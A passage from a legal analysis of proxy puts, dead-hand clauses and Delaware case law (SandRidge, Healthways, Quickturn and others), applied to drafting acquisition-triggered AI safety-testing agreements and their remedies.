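The evidence about financing made the first warning look worse. Morgan Stanley, SandRidge's own financial adviser, had offered to supply the money if TPG-Axon won, for a 1% commitment fee and another 2% on any bonds SandRidge issued to pay off the old ones. If SandRidge had needed the full $4.3 billion, those fees would have been $43 million and $86 million. The board told the court that the likely cost was only $17 million, because the company could repay noteholders with the $2.6 billion it had from selling oil fields in Texas. But when SandRidge announced that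 sale, it had promised some of the proceeds to capital spending and general purposes.

Strine thought the uncertainty about the put was harmful, even though few holders would give up notes worth more than the company was offering. Credit markets can move quickly, the board had made two contradictory statements about the danger, and a few percentage points might decide the contest. He had the impression that the directors found the uncertainty useful.

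### Why the court chose Unocal

The two sides proposed opposite standards of review. The board wanted the business judgment rule, which Strine considered about as close to no review as Delaware law comes. Directors fighting for their seats have an obvious motive for leaving a threat in place, and the rule would have given him little room to ask whether this board had acted on that motive.

Kallick wanted the Blasius standard, which applies only when the directors' main purpose is to obstruct the vote. A proxy put rarely meets that test, because lenders may have asked for it for their own honest reasons, but it still gives the incumbents an advantage. A court that relied on Blasius alone would have to condemn the clause as an attack on the vote or leave it largely unexamined.

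Unocal review allowed for something in between, because the board had to disclose and defend its actual reasons. Strine added that judges should apply the test with special sensitivity when the stockholders' vote is at stake. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in Coster a decade later.

He wrote that Unocal governs both a board's decision to agree to a proxy put and its later decision whether to approve candidates. Only the later decision was in dispute. The Kallick opinion includes little about how the clause got into the notes, which dated from 2008 onwards and had brought in valuable financing. Hamermesh, a professor of corporate law, likewise observes in the commentary *Kallick v. Sandridge Energy, Inc* that the case was about what to do with an existing clause.

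The statement about signing is therefore a dictum, but it is the part that matters most for an acquisition-triggered safety obligation, because a stockholder who objected to one would be challenging the board's decision to sign it. Strine wrote that a contract has "clear defensive value" if it imposes a penalty on the company and therefore on potential acquirers or stockholders seeking a new board. A heavy payment due on a takeover would fit that description, whatever cause the money went to. He also noted that directors can pass a reasonableness test, so applying Unocal doesn't settle the outcome.

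SandRidge's directors would have had trouble defending their agreement to the put if Kallick had challenged it. Daniel Jordan, an independent director who was on the board when SandRidge issued the notes, could not remember hearing about the put before TPG-Axon's campaign. No one produced evidence that the company had bargained over it, and Strine assumed that management had accepted it without resistance or input from the board. The law firm Paul Weiss read the two decisions as a warning about process and advised companies to review such provisions carefully.

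### When a board may withhold approval

Lamb had decided that a board could approve candidates it opposed, and Strine held that it usually must. Directors may refuse only if they determine that handing control to the challengers would breach the directors' own duty of loyalty, for example because the challengers are known looters, lack integrity, or have a specific plan that would endanger the company's ability to meet its obligations to creditors. It is not enough for the incumbents to believe that they are better qualified and have a better strategy, since every board that seeks re-election believes that.

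The SandRidge board's main other objection was that the candidates lacked experience in finding and producing oil, particularly in the company's main field in Kansas and Oklahoma. The seven candidates included a former head of a gas pipeline group, a former chief financial officer of CBS and a director of an energy distributor who had earlier worked for BP and Amoco. Jordan conceded that the board had found nothing to suggest they were people of ill repute.

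Jordan mainly objected that stockholders would be confused if the board approved the candidates for one purpose and opposed them for another. Strine dismissed this, reasoning that the law trusts stockholders to vote on mergers and elections, which would make no sense if they could not follow such a distinction.

The board also said noteholders might sue if it approved the candidates in bad faith. Jordan had already testified that approving them would not violate any duty to the noteholders. After an hour's break, the company's own lawyer asked a leading question, and Jordan agreed that a lawsuit was possible.

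The two opinions can lead to different results. Suppose directors sincerely believe that the challengers will sell the company for half its value. Under Lamb's wording, they might be unable to approve the challengers, because they think the election would be materially adverse to stockholders. Under Strine's, they would probably have to approve them, because disagreements about strategy are for stockholders to settle. Strine presented his rule as an application of Amylin, but he had to narrow Lamb's footnote about ignoring noteholders. He explained that directors owe noteholders the same limited contractual good faith here as in any other decision. The Delaware Supreme Court has affirmed only Amylin.

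### Whether a new board makes a loan riskier

Lenders have a serious argument for proxy puts. They set an interest rate after looking at a company's management and plans. New directors can borrow more, sell the assets that bring in cash or pay that cash out to stockholders. Even without a merger, existing noteholders would then bear more risk for the same interest, as RJR Nabisco's bondholders did after its buyout.

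SandRidge's board also suggested that if it approved rivals merely to escape the clause, future lenders would see the company as one that evades its promises and would charge it more. Michael Johnson, a Morgan Stanley banker who advised the board, testified that an effect on price was highly likely.

Strine answered that lenders can protect themselves more directly with covenants that cap the company's debt or require enough earnings to cover the interest, and that apply to old and new directors alike. He also found that the evidence contradicted the argument. Johnson had testified that a change in control would not affect market conditions for SandRidge's bonds, and his own bank was ready to lend $4.3 billion to a company run by TPG-Axon's candidates. The fund had said it did not want SandRidge to borrow more and might sell assets, partly to lower the company's cost of capital. Neither the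 board nor its adviser offered reliable market evidence that lenders value a trigger that depends only on a new board majority.

He treated acquisitions differently. Lenders care about a merger or a debt-financed purchase because it can change how much a company owes and so impair its ability to repay. A change of directors alone has no such direct effect. This distinction supports using an acquisition as the trigger for a safety obligation, provided the drafter can explain why a change of owner endangers testing. A new owner may have its own models and release schedule, may have had no part in making the promise, and can move staff and computers elsewhere.

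This answer to the lenders depends heavily on the facts of one case. The court had two depositions and decided the day after the hearing. SandRidge's notes were trading above face value, credit was easy to get, and no noteholder was a party to the case to defend the clause. In early 2009, when Amylin's notes traded at 55 cents on the dollar, few banks would have made Morgan Stanley's offer. A lender that could prove it had charged a lower rate in exchange for a proxy put would have a better argument than the one SandRidge's directors made on lenders' behalf.

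### What the injunction did, and how people misread it

On March 8, 2013, Strine granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before a full trial. The board could not ask for more revocations, rely on those it had already collected or impede TPG-Axon's campaign in any way until it approved the fund's candidates for the limited purpose of the put.

He did not order the directors to approve anyone, although Kallick's original complaint had asked for that. Judges hesitate to compel a party to act before trial, and Hamermesh thought the narrower order no less effective. It required the board to stop campaigning unless it approved the candidates. The board approved them on March 12, according to *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc., et al*, an account by BLB&G, one of the law firms that represented Kallick. A day later the company settled with the fund. The Oklahoma City station News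 9 (2013) reported that four people from TPG-Axon's side would join the board immediately and that the board would decide by June 30 whether Ward would stay.

Summaries often make the ruling sound broader than it was. BLB&G writes that the opinion "eliminated" entrenched boards' ability to use proxy puts against their own removal and that the directors "had breached" their duties, but Strine found only a likely breach on a preliminary record. BLB&G also lists criminals and people of ill repute as the candidates a board may refuse to approve, and omits those whose plans would endanger repayment. Law360's headline, *SandRidge Ruling Hands Activist Investors New Tool*, is more accurate, since the decision did give challengers a way to demand approval.

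Neither court struck down a clause. In Amylin, the judge interpreted the indenture, and the lenders waived the clause in the credit agreement. In SandRidge, the six indentures and the credit agreement stayed in force, and the judge restricted the board's campaign.

SandRidge Energy did not have a dead-hand put either. The extracts it published show that the definition in its credit agreement had almost the same wording as the one in Amylin's, but without the exclusion for candidates first nominated through a proxy contest.

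| Contract | Period over which the board is compared | Who must approve new directors | Can the board approve challengers? | Result if triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amylin indenture | From the issue date until the notes mature | A majority of the continuing directors | Yes | Holders can sell notes back at 100% |
| Amylin credit agreement | Any 24 months | Continuing directors who make up a majority of the board | No | Event of default |
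| SandRidge indentures | Any two years | Two-thirds of the continuing directors | Yes | Company must offer to buy notes at 101% |
| SandRidge credit agreement | Any 24 months | Continuing directors who make up a majority of the board | Yes | Event of default |

The difference determined what the court could do, because Strine's order pressured the directors to use a power they had. Under a clause like the one in Amylin's credit agreement, they would have had no such power, and the order would have silenced the board without removing the threat to voters. Healthways, decided the following year, raised that problem.

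### A board trigger in a safety agreement

The simplest response is for a drafter to omit the new-majority trigger. An activist fund might then win control of an AI developer's board and end outside testing without buying the company, but an ordinary covenant that required testing regardless of who the directors were would cover that case without any trigger. A board trigger adds something only if the duty is meant to increase when stockholders elect new directors, and then stockholders have to weigh that extra burden when they vote.

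If the parties still want a trigger tied to a new board majority, they can draft it to avoid some of the disputes in these cases. They can state that approving a candidate does not mean recommending one. They can require approval from only a simple majority of the continuing directors, so that a minority of the board can't preserve the threat of the trigger by withholding approval. They can also specify when the board may refuse to approve a candidate.

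The last provision would need some thought, because SandRidge's examples concern lenders, who want repayment. Strine accepted that different contracts address different concerns, and that a counterparty's expectations affect how a board should use its discretion. The holder of a safety promise could therefore argue that a board may refuse to approve candidates who have announced they will break the promise, because those candidates threaten a specific legal obligation. The argument would be much weaker against candidates who think the developer spends too much on testing but would perform the contract as written. They would resemble TPG-Axon's candidates, who disagreed with the incumbents about how to run the company.

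## Dead-hand triggers that the board cannot lift

A dead-hand clause would have left SandRidge's directors unable to remove the threat of default from the shareholder vote, because only the lenders could have waived the default. Takeover lawyers first used the term for a type of poison pill, and two Delaware cases from 1998 show why judges distrust dead-hand provisions.

### Two poison pills

A poison pill, formally called a rights plan, is a takeover defence that a board adopts without involving a lender. If anyone acquires more than a set stake, the plan lets every stockholder except the acquirer buy new shares at a discount. Toll Brothers, a luxury homebuilder, adopted one in June 1997 with a threshold of 15%. If a bidder crossed it, every other stockholder could buy $200 worth of stock for $100, which would greatly dilute the bidder's holding.

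A board can normally redeem (cancel) the rights issued under a poison pill, so a bidder can run a proxy contest to elect directors who will redeem them. The Delaware Supreme Court relied partly on this possibility when it first allowed pills, in Moran v. Household International (1985). Until June 2007, Toll Brothers' plan let only the directors who were in office before the plan, or successors they had recommended or approved, redeem the rights, so nobody could redeem them if a bidder replaced the whole board.

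A stockholder sued, and in *Carmody v. Toll Brothers, Inc.* (1998) Vice Chancellor Jacobs refused to dismiss the case. He saw two conflicts between the plan and Delaware's corporation statute. The statute allows some directors to have more voting power than others only if the company's charter provides for it, and the complaint alleged that Toll Brothers' charter did not. The statute also gives the board power to manage the company unless the charter limits that power, and the plan stopped a future board from clearing the way for a sale.

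The company compared its continuing directors to a special committee, to which any board may delegate a task. Jacobs answered that a later board can abolish a committee but could not have abolished this arrangement before the rights expired.

Jacobs also found that the complaint supported two claims that the directors had breached their duties. Only the incumbents could let a bid through, so stockholders who wanted one to succeed would have to vote for them. That supported a claim under Blasius, because voting for anyone else would be pointless. Under Unocal, the plan could count as coercive for the same reason, and as preclusive because few bidders would pay for a proxy contest that couldn't remove the pill. He didn't strike down the pill, because on a motion to dismiss a judge assumes that the complaint's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

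The Delaware Supreme Court did strike one down later that year. Mentor Graphics had offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn Design Systems and announced that it would try to replace the board. Quickturn's directors responded by replacing the dead-hand feature in their pill with a six-month delay. During the six months after an election, a new majority could not redeem the rights if that would help whoever had nominated or financed its members. The directors also amended a bylaw so that stockholders would wait about three months for a special meeting. Together, these changes meant Mentor would need at least nine months to complete a purchase.

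The Court of Chancery accepted that the bid posed a threat, because stockholders might sell too cheaply, but it found the six-month delay disproportionate under Unocal. Holland (1998), writing for the Supreme Court in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro*, affirmed on a different ground. Quickturn's charter did not limit the board's powers, so the old directors could not stop new ones from using them. The delay was invalid even though it was short and covered only one subject, because that subject was the possible sale of the company. It would also have kept the new directors from carrying out their duties to stockholders.

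The statutory argument is weaker against a dead-hand clause in a loan. A pill is the company's own creation, so a ban on redeeming it takes away a power the board would otherwise have, whereas the right to declare a default belongs to the lenders from the start. A new board can still ask for a waiver or refinance the debt, though it may have to pay. A stockholder who objects to the clause will therefore usually challenge the directors' decision to agree to it. Quickturn is still an awkward precedent for a safety obligation triggered by an acquisition, because the device in that case obstructed a sale as well as an election.

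### A look-back that can cover three elections

Healthways, a Tennessee wellness company, agreed to a dead-hand clause in 2012. Like Amylin's credit agreement, its loan agreement compared the board's membership over any 24 months and excluded directors whose first nomination resulted from "an actual or threatened solicitation of proxies" by someone other than the board. The word "threatened" extended the exclusion to candidates whom the board accepted to avoid a proxy contest.

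New directors count as original members once they have served for 24 months, as under Amylin's loan. The example below assumes that all nine directors stand for election every year and that the challengers' nominees who won earlier keep their seats.

| Annual meeting | Challengers' result | Directors who do not count as continuing | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2027 | Win three seats | 3 of 9 | No |
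| June 8, 2028 | Win one more | 4 of 9 | No |
| June 7, 2029 | Win one more | 5 of 9 | Yes |
| June 14, 2029 (if the company holds the third meeting a week later) | Win one more | 2 of 9 | No |

On June 7, 2029, the first three winners will have been on the board for a few days less than 24 months, so the third election triggers the default. If that election were held a week later, they would count as original members. The challengers can't go faster by winning five seats at once, or three and then two, because either result would trigger the clause sooner.

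Mark Lebovitch, a lawyer for the stockholders who sued Healthways, argued that the clause made challengers wait for three elections, one more than a staggered board does. The wait could have been even longer because of when the company held its meetings. It met in late June in 2014 and scheduled its next meeting for May 19, 2015. If it had met in May again in 2016, all three elections would have fallen within 24 months.

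### Eight days after the vote

Healthways' 2010 loan agreement contained an ordinary proxy put. In 2012 the New York State Common Retirement Fund proposed that the company end its staggered board. On May 31 stockholders supported the proposal by about ten to one in a nonbinding vote, against the board's wishes. On June 8 the company signed a new $400 million agreement with a group of banks, with SunTrust as their agent. The proxy put in this agreement included the dead-hand exclusion.

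The board agreed to phase out the staggered terms in October 2013. Lebovitch called this concession a freebie, because the loan now slowed challengers more than the staggered board had.

Two months later North Tide Capital, which owned 11% of the stock, publicly urged the board to remove the chief executive, and it later nominated four candidates. The company settled in June 2014 by nominating three of them itself. They joined an eleven-member board, but under the loan's terms they counted as non-continuing directors because their nominations came from a threatened contest. If challengers won three more seats, six of the eleven directors would be non-continuing and the loan would be in default, so a cautious investor would have nominated only two candidates.

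The default would have been expensive for Healthways, which at the end of 2014 had $231 million of long-term debt that the lenders might have called in and about $162 million of current assets. The stock market valued the company at roughly $700 million.

In March 2014, Pontiac General Employees Retirement System, a pension fund and shareholder, asked the company for its records on the clause. According to the fund's complaint, the company produced nothing to show that anyone had negotiated over the clause, or that the company had received the kind of exceptional benefit the Amylin opinion described. The fund sued the directors and SunTrust that June.

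### Why stockholders could sue before a contest

Healthways argued that the claim was not ripe, meaning that the court should wait because the dispute might never arise. Its lawyer, William Lafferty, listed what would have to happen first: a stockholder proposes enough candidates, the board rejects them, the stockholder runs a contest and wins, and the lenders refuse a waiver and then choose to declare a default. The board had not mentioned the clause during North Tide's campaign.

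At the October 2014 hearing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, Laster compared the clause to artillery on a hill above a town. Someone must load and fire it before a shell lands, but the people below change their behavior as soon as they see it. Lafferty replied that stockholders could avoid the danger by proposing candidates to the board without threatening a contest. Laster was unimpressed by a solution that required challengers to go through the incumbents.

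He also worried that the time limit for suing might run out while stockholders waited for the claim to become ripe, since a claim for breach of duty generally arises when directors act. Lafferty conceded that he had no definite answer.

Laster ruled that afternoon that the claim was ripe and identified two injuries stockholders were already suffering. The first was deterrence, since the clause affected decisions about whether to run a contest and how hard to bargain for seats. An effective deterrent never has to be used, so a court that waited for its use would never review it. The second injury was that three sitting directors had a lesser status than their colleagues, which Jacobs had treated in Toll Brothers as a possible breach of the statute.

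The clause's deterrent effect alone would probably have made the claim ripe. Laster said he could not distinguish Toll Brothers, where the claim was ripe because the pill discouraged a proxy contest, even though none was under way. He also cited Moran, where the challengers' claim was ripe but they lost after a trial because the evidence showed that the pill did not interfere much with proxy contests. Laster limited the ripe claim at Healthways to the board's decision to adopt the clause. A later failure to obtain a waiver might give rise to a separate claim.

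His reasoning extends to clauses triggered by an acquisition. He noted that Delaware courts regularly hear challenges to defensive terms in merger agreements when no rival bidder has appeared, because those terms may be the reason none has. A stockholder could presumably challenge a safety obligation on the same ground soon after an AI developer signed it. The developer should therefore prepare its defence before signing, while the directors can still put their reasons on record.

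### The claim against the bank

Pontiac accused SunTrust of aiding and abetting the directors' breach of duty. This claim requires proof that the directors breached a duty, that the outsider knowingly participated and that the breach caused harm. SunTrust's lawyer, Greg Murphy, said he knew of no earlier suit against a lender on this theory over such a clause. He argued that banks are entitled to seek the best terms they can get and should not have to police their borrowers' directors.

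Laster agreed that a party bargaining at arm's length may push as hard as it likes on price. A bank could demand 20% interest, because the only conflict is between lender and borrower. A dead-hand clause also creates a conflict within the borrower, because the directors who benefit from the clause have a personal reason not to resist it. A counterparty that exploits this conflict loses the usual protection for hard bargaining, though it is not automatically liable.

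Murphy said lenders want the clause because they like to know who their borrowers are. Laster thought this made sense for a private company but less for a public one, whose shares change hands constantly and whose chief executive may leave within a few years. He asked how often lenders invoke such clauses, and Murphy said infrequently. More often they would waive the default or use it to renegotiate the loan, which suggests that the clause is mainly useful as leverage.

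Murphy also defended the clause as "market", meaning a standard term. Laster said he would take custom into account but added that "at the time of a riot, rioting is market."

He refused to dismiss the claim. At that stage he only had to find it reasonably conceivable that SunTrust had participated knowingly, and he relied on three circumstances. An earlier loan agreement had no dead-hand feature, the new agreement added one while stockholders were pressing for change, and courts had warned lenders about such terms in published opinions. He cited both Amylin and SandRidge as warnings, but the court decided SandRidge in March 2013, nine months after Healthways signed the loan in June 2012, so SunTrust could only have known about Amylin when the loan was signed.

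### The settlement and Laster's correction

The parties filed a settlement in February 2015, and the lenders removed the dead-hand clause by amendment in April. They charged no fee, although lenders often want one for giving up a right. For the next three years, management also had to explain to the board any change-of-control term affecting director elections in a contract worth $20 million or more. Management also had to review existing contracts for similar terms. In return, the stockholders released their claims over the 2012 loan.

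Laster doubted that the stockholders could have won more at trial. The duty to inform the board went beyond anything he could have ordered, and he valued it because he kept seeing cases where directors did not know what their companies had signed.

The company agreed to pay the fund's lawyers $1.2 million. Laster checked the figure by treating it as 10% to 15% of the benefit to stockholders, which implied a benefit of $8 million to $12 million, or 1% to 2% of the company's market value. He suspected the benefit was larger but admitted he had no firm economic basis for a number. Share-price studies are therefore a better guide to what such a clause costs.

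In the transcript of that hearing, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Pontiac General Employees Retirement System v. John W. Ballantine* (2015), Laster said that people had often misrepresented or misunderstood the 2014 ruling. They had reacted as if he had found the directors and the bank liable, but he had decided only that the claims could conceivably succeed. He had made no findings of fact, and he said the evidence might have shown that his first assessment was wrong.

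Laster's ruling concerned a dead-hand proxy put that a company adopted in the shadow of a proxy contest. It did not address lenders' rights to call in a loan when a borrower breaks a debt covenant, or similar protections that leave the stockholders' vote alone. Many readers had also taken it to cover any change-of-control provision in any loan agreement, a view Laster called "specious". He said "silly" was the nice word for the idea that every lender with such a clause was now liable for aiding and abetting.

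The stockholders could well have lost. Delaware law lets a company's charter shield directors from damages for carelessness. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts. SunTrust could have disputed how much it knew. Pontiac had never asked for damages anyway.

A safety obligation triggered only by an acquisition therefore falls outside the Healthways ruling, although a stockholder could use its reasoning about deterrence and conflicts of interest. If a developer signed the obligation a week after an investor demanded new directors, a judge could draw the same inference from the timing that Laster drew from the eight days at Healthways.

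### Arris, and the trial that never came

Arris, a maker of cable equipment, also faced a lawsuit over a proxy put. The defendants removed the clause, which left the court with nothing to decide about its validity. When Laster considered the lawyers' fee, he thought the Healthways lawyers had achieved more than those in the Arris case, because their settlement added the new controls and the clause they attacked was particularly potent.

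Lebovitch told the court in 2014 that his side had been working with several other companies that were also removing their clauses. Lafferty mentioned other lawsuits over puts that had no real chance of taking effect. Joel Friedlander, another of Pontiac's lawyers, argued that if companies could end each case cheaply by deleting the clause, lawyers would have little reason to sue, while banks and directors would still have reasons to agree to new clauses.

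The pattern also helps explain why the law remains unsettled. A company that has been sued can usually ask its banks for an amendment, and neither side gains much from defending the clause at trial. In May 2015 Friedlander said that nobody had yet litigated the full defence of a dead-hand proxy put. Since then, no Delaware court appears to have decided the question after a trial. Amylin's remarks are dicta and Healthways ended in a settlement, so a drafter can't point to a ruling that such a clause is valid or void.

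Nobody seems to publish a regular count of these clauses, so it is hard to say how common they are now. Two lawyers have given their impressions. Lebovitch told the court in 2014 that many proxy puts allowed the board to approve challengers and that he thought proxy puts had become rarer since Amylin. In 2015, Friedlander still described the dead-hand version as not uncommon.

Public companies generally file their major credit agreements with the securities regulator, so anyone can check them for a dead-hand clause. Its definition of "Continuing Director" will exclude directors who took office because of an actual or threatened proxy solicitation. Private AI developers do not have to file their credit agreements, so a safety organisation would have to ask to see them. It should ask before signing its own agreement with the developer, since a default under that agreement might also put the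 developer in default on its other debts.

### What a counterparty risks now

Two later Delaware Supreme Court rulings make it harder to hold an outsider liable for directors' breaches of duty. Both concerned buyers of companies, but banks and safety organisations also bargain at arm's length and would probably get similar protection.

The first, in December 2024, arose from the private equity firm Vista's purchase of Mindbody, a software company, for $36.50 a share. Mindbody's chief executive favoured Vista and tipped it off that a sale was coming before other bidders knew. Mindbody then left this out of the statement it sent stockholders before they voted on the deal. The trial court held Vista liable along with the chief executive for damages of $1 a share, because Vista had promised in the merger agreement to correct errors in the statement and had not done so.

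The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the findings against the chief executive but reversed the one against Vista. An outsider is liable only if it substantially assists the breach, and Vista had merely failed to act. The outsider must also know that the director or officer is breaching a duty and that its own conduct is improper. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Continues to Narrow Aiding and Abetting Liability for Acquirers*, the court rejected signals in earlier cases that proving the outsider should have known might be enough.

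The second ruling, on June 17, 2025, concerned the Canadian company TC Energy's 2016 purchase of Columbia Pipeline Group for about $10 billion. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the trial judge had found that TC Energy exploited the weaknesses of Columbia's negotiators, broke an agreement restricting its approaches and kept quiet about misleading statements to stockholders. The Supreme Court overturned a judgment of nearly $200 million. *Delaware Supreme Court Reaffirms Protection of Arm’s-Length Bargaining* (Bookout, Larkin and Micheletti, 2025) describes the test as actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial, active assistance. In both cases the buyer had reviewed the statement to stockholders, but Richards, Layton & Finger's *Del. Supreme Court Clarifies Elements* (2025) notes that neither buyer had supplied comments that directly caused the errors.

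Pontiac's complaint would be weaker today. It alleged that the lenders "knew or should have known" that the clause was invalid, but showing that they should have known no longer helps. Laster's point that earlier opinions should have put SunTrust on notice has the same weakness. A stockholder would now need evidence, such as an internal email discussing Amylin, that people at the bank understood that the directors were breaching their duties and that the bank was wrong to help.

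Participation would be easier to prove against a bank that drafted a dead-hand clause and insisted on it, because that is more active than failing to correct someone else's document. In the Mindbody ruling, the Supreme Court also preserved liability for a buyer that tries to create or exploit a conflict of interest on the board. It cited an older case that bars bidders from extracting terms that require directors to put their own interests ahead of stockholders'. Laster made much the same objection to SunTrust's clause, so his theory survives, though it is now harder to prove.

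A safety organisation can keep this risk low. It can bargain as hard as it likes over testing, auditors and funding, but it should not offer the developer's directors seats on its own board, promote the agreement as a way to keep them in office or ask for a trigger that depends on who wins a board election. Its emails would be evidence in any lawsuit, so its staff should write down the safety reason for each term when they propose it.

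An organisation that acted honestly might owe stockholders no damages, but a court might still refuse to enforce the clause it had bargained for. The two recent rulings deal only with liability for someone else's breach. Lamb's warning in Amylin, that a term hostile to voting rights would probably put noteholders on notice, concerned whether they could enforce the term.

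## Setting the consequence and showing what the company gains

The consequence of triggering a clause determines how much a buyer has to pay, and so how many buyers the clause discourages. It also affects what the board must show the company gains in return. Bond puts are a useful starting point because their cost is easy to calculate.

### What a put at 101% costs

Suppose a company has issued $1 billion of bonds that holders can sell back at 101% of face value after an acquisition. If they all do, the company pays $1.01 billion. The table shows what the holders gain at four market prices.

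| Market price per $100 of face value | Value of the bonds | Holders' gain from using the put |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $800 million | $210 million |
| 95 | $950 million | $60 million |
| 101 | $1.01 billion | Nothing |
| 105 | $1.05 billion | Nothing (they would lose $40 million) |

The contract is the same in every row. The price might be 80 because interest rates have risen since the company issued the bonds, in which case a buyer has to replace a cheap loan with one at current rates. It might also be 80 because investors doubt that the company can repay. Either way, the burden on a buyer depends on conditions at the time of the deal, which nobody knew when the parties signed the contract.

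The deal can change the bonds' price. *The effect of change-in-control covenants on takeovers* (Billett, Jiang and Lie, 2010) found that bonds without a put lost an average of 6.76% on news of a leveraged buyout. A bond that fell by that much from 105 would trade at about 97.9, and a put at 101% of face value would then be worth $31 million to the holders of a $1 billion issue.

If the company owes more on the put than it can readily raise in cash, holders can extract more than the difference between the put price and the market price, according to a model in David (1998), *Pricing the Strategic Value of Poison Put Bonds*. Even small holders acting separately can do this, because they can threaten to force the company into a reorganisation or raise its borrowing costs.

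A rich buyer can repay $1.01 billion from cash or borrow it cheaply, while an investment firm that has already borrowed most of the purchase price may have to abandon the deal. The likeliest buyers of a leading AI developer include some of the world's richest companies, so a repayment clause could deter bidders with less money but have little effect on these companies.

### Four consequences for a safety agreement

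Suppose investors value an AI developer at $32 billion on its own, and a buyer is willing to pay up to $40 billion for it. The developer has promised that for five years after any sale, it will let outside testers examine each new model, at a cost of $60 million a year.

If the consequence is only a duty to keep testing, the buyer takes on a cost of $300 million and might reduce its offer by that amount, or 0.75%. The cost depends on the work involved, not on interest rates. Delay may add a second cost, which is harder to estimate and which a board would miss if it counted only the testers' fees. A model held back for a month to await test results earns nothing during that month.

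A fixed payment is simpler to calculate. At 1% of the price, the buyer owes $400 million and can still offer $39.6 billion, which is $7.6 billion more than the developer is worth on its own. At 30%, it owes $12 billion and can offer only $28 billion. The stockholders would refuse and lose the chance of an $8 billion gain. On these figures, any payment above $8 billion, or 20% of the price, prevents the sale. If the developer were worth only $34 billion to the buyer, any payment above $2 billion would prevent it.

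Termination fees offer a rough guide to what judges will tolerate. A company that agrees to be bought often promises to pay that buyer a fee if it later accepts a better offer. Griffith and Reisel (2017), in *Dead Hand Proxy Puts and Shareholder Value*, note that Delaware courts usually accept fees of about 3% of the deal's value and warn that fees above 5% may be excessive, though there is no fixed limit. For the invented developer, those percentages come to $1.2 billion and $2 billion. The comparison isn't exact. A termination fee compensates a disappointed bidder and is owed only if a rival succeeds, whereas a safety payment would burden every buyer, so a drafter should aim well below 3%.

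A payment also has a practical weakness. The buyer could pay the $400 million and stop testing the next day.

The third possible consequence is the loss of a licence. Suppose the developer licenses technology from the holder of the safety promise, and the licence ends when someone buys the developer. A buyer with its own version of the technology would lose nothing, but if the developer's main product depends on the licence, the loss might cost more than the 30% payment. As with the put, the size of this consequence isn't fixed when the parties sign. Losing the licence could even reduce safety if it covered testing software. A better version would end the licence only if the buyer refused to accept the testing duty in writing.

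The last option is to put money aside before any sale. The developer deposits $300 million with a bank, which holds it in escrow under written instructions. If someone buys the developer within ten years, the bank pays the testers' invoices. Otherwise, the bank returns the money to the developer. The testers don't have to rely on the buyer to pay them, and the holder doesn't have to sue for the money.

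The developer pays part of the cost even if there is no sale. If the account earns 4% and the developer borrows at 9%, keeping $300 million there costs $15 million a year. The money also can't give testers access to a model, so the most practical arrangement is probably a duty to provide access and an account that pays for the testing.

### Penalties and orders to perform

Parties to a contract may agree in advance on a sum, known as liquidated damages, that one of them will pay for breaking it. A Delaware court will enforce the sum if the loss was hard to estimate when they signed and the amount was reasonable. If the sum is out of proportion to any likely loss and serves mainly to frighten the other side into performing, the court treats it as a penalty and will not enforce it. The injured party can then recover only the loss it proves.

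The Delaware Supreme Court applied this test in Brazen v. Bell Atlantic (1997) and upheld a termination fee of up to $550 million in the merger of two telephone companies. The fee was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value.

If the invented developer's new owner stopped the testing, a safety organisation could cite the $300 million that replacement tests would cost. That figure would support a payment of $400 million far better than one of $12 billion. Contract damages normally compensate a party to the contract for its own losses, so the organisation would have difficulty justifying the larger payment by the harm an untested model might do to the public, even if that harm could exceed $12 billion.

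The penalty rule applies to payments for a breach. A developer does not break a promise by being bought, and neither does a company when its bondholders exercise a put. In Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who had joined competitors. The court treated not competing as a condition of receiving the money and did not ask whether the amount was reasonable.

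A drafter might therefore describe the $12 billion payment as a condition of the sale, but this is risky because the partnership in Ainslie withheld a benefit, whereas the developer would be making a new payment to an outsider. Even if a court accepted the label, stockholders could challenge the directors for agreeing to a payment that no bidder could afford.

The holder will often want the tests more than the money. Under a remedy called specific performance, a court can order a party to do what it promised if money would be an inadequate substitute, the terms are definite enough to enforce and the order would not be unfair. In 2001 Strine, then a vice chancellor, applied New York law and ordered Tyson Foods to complete its purchase of the meat company IBP. Safety testing seems a good candidate for this remedy because damages would not show what an omitted test would have found.

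But judges are reluctant to supervise complicated work for years. An order to "maintain a leading safety programme" would invite repeated disputes about whether the company had complied. A judge could more easily enforce a promise to give a named tester access to each model 30 days before release, and not to release the model until the tester has delivered a report. If the buyer broke that promise, the judge could forbid the release without having to supervise the testing.

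The contract can also state that both sides consider money an inadequate remedy. Delaware judges usually respect such a statement, though they keep the final decision. The drafter must make sure that no other clause contradicts it. For example, if the contract makes a $400 million payment the holder's only remedy, the buyer can stop testing by paying that amount.

### What lenders pay for an acquisition trigger

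Lenders pay for a put by accepting a lower interest rate. Early studies disagreed about how much lower. An often-cited study by Leland Crabbe of bonds from 1988 and 1989 found a reduction of 24 to 32 basis points, which shrank as the fear of buyouts faded. On a $1 billion bond, a reduction of 24 to 32 basis points would save the company $2.4 million to $3.2 million a year.

*Coupon Resets Versus Poison Puts* (1994), a study of industrial companies, found that investors placed no value on puts but accepted rates 32 basis points lower in return for a coupon reset, which changes the bond's interest rate after a damaging event such as a buyout. A reset compensates holders who keep their bonds, while a put lets them sell the bonds back to the company. A safety duty that tightens after a sale is closer to a reset, because the holder wants to keep the relationship going.

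Cheaper debt does not necessarily leave stockholders better off. Cook and Easterwood (1994), in *Poison Put Bonds*, studied companies that issued debt in 1988 and 1989. When the new debt included a put, stockholders lost and existing bondholders gained. Debt without a put had no effect on either group. Their explanation, the "mutual interest hypothesis", is that the clause protects managers from a takeover and happens to protect bondholders too. Laster made the same point about lenders and directors two decades later.

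Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *Poison Bonds* (Renjie and Xia, 2023) describes a 1994 study of 226 bonds in which share prices rose more when a company announced a bond with a put than when it announced an ordinary bond. Most of the work the paper reviews treats the clause as a sensible bargain between stockholders and lenders.

Billett and colleagues tested whether puts protect bondholders and deter takeovers. Unprotected bonds lost value on news of a leveraged buyout, while protected ones gained an average of 2.30%. But the sample was only 49 bond issues from 18 companies, and just ten were protected.

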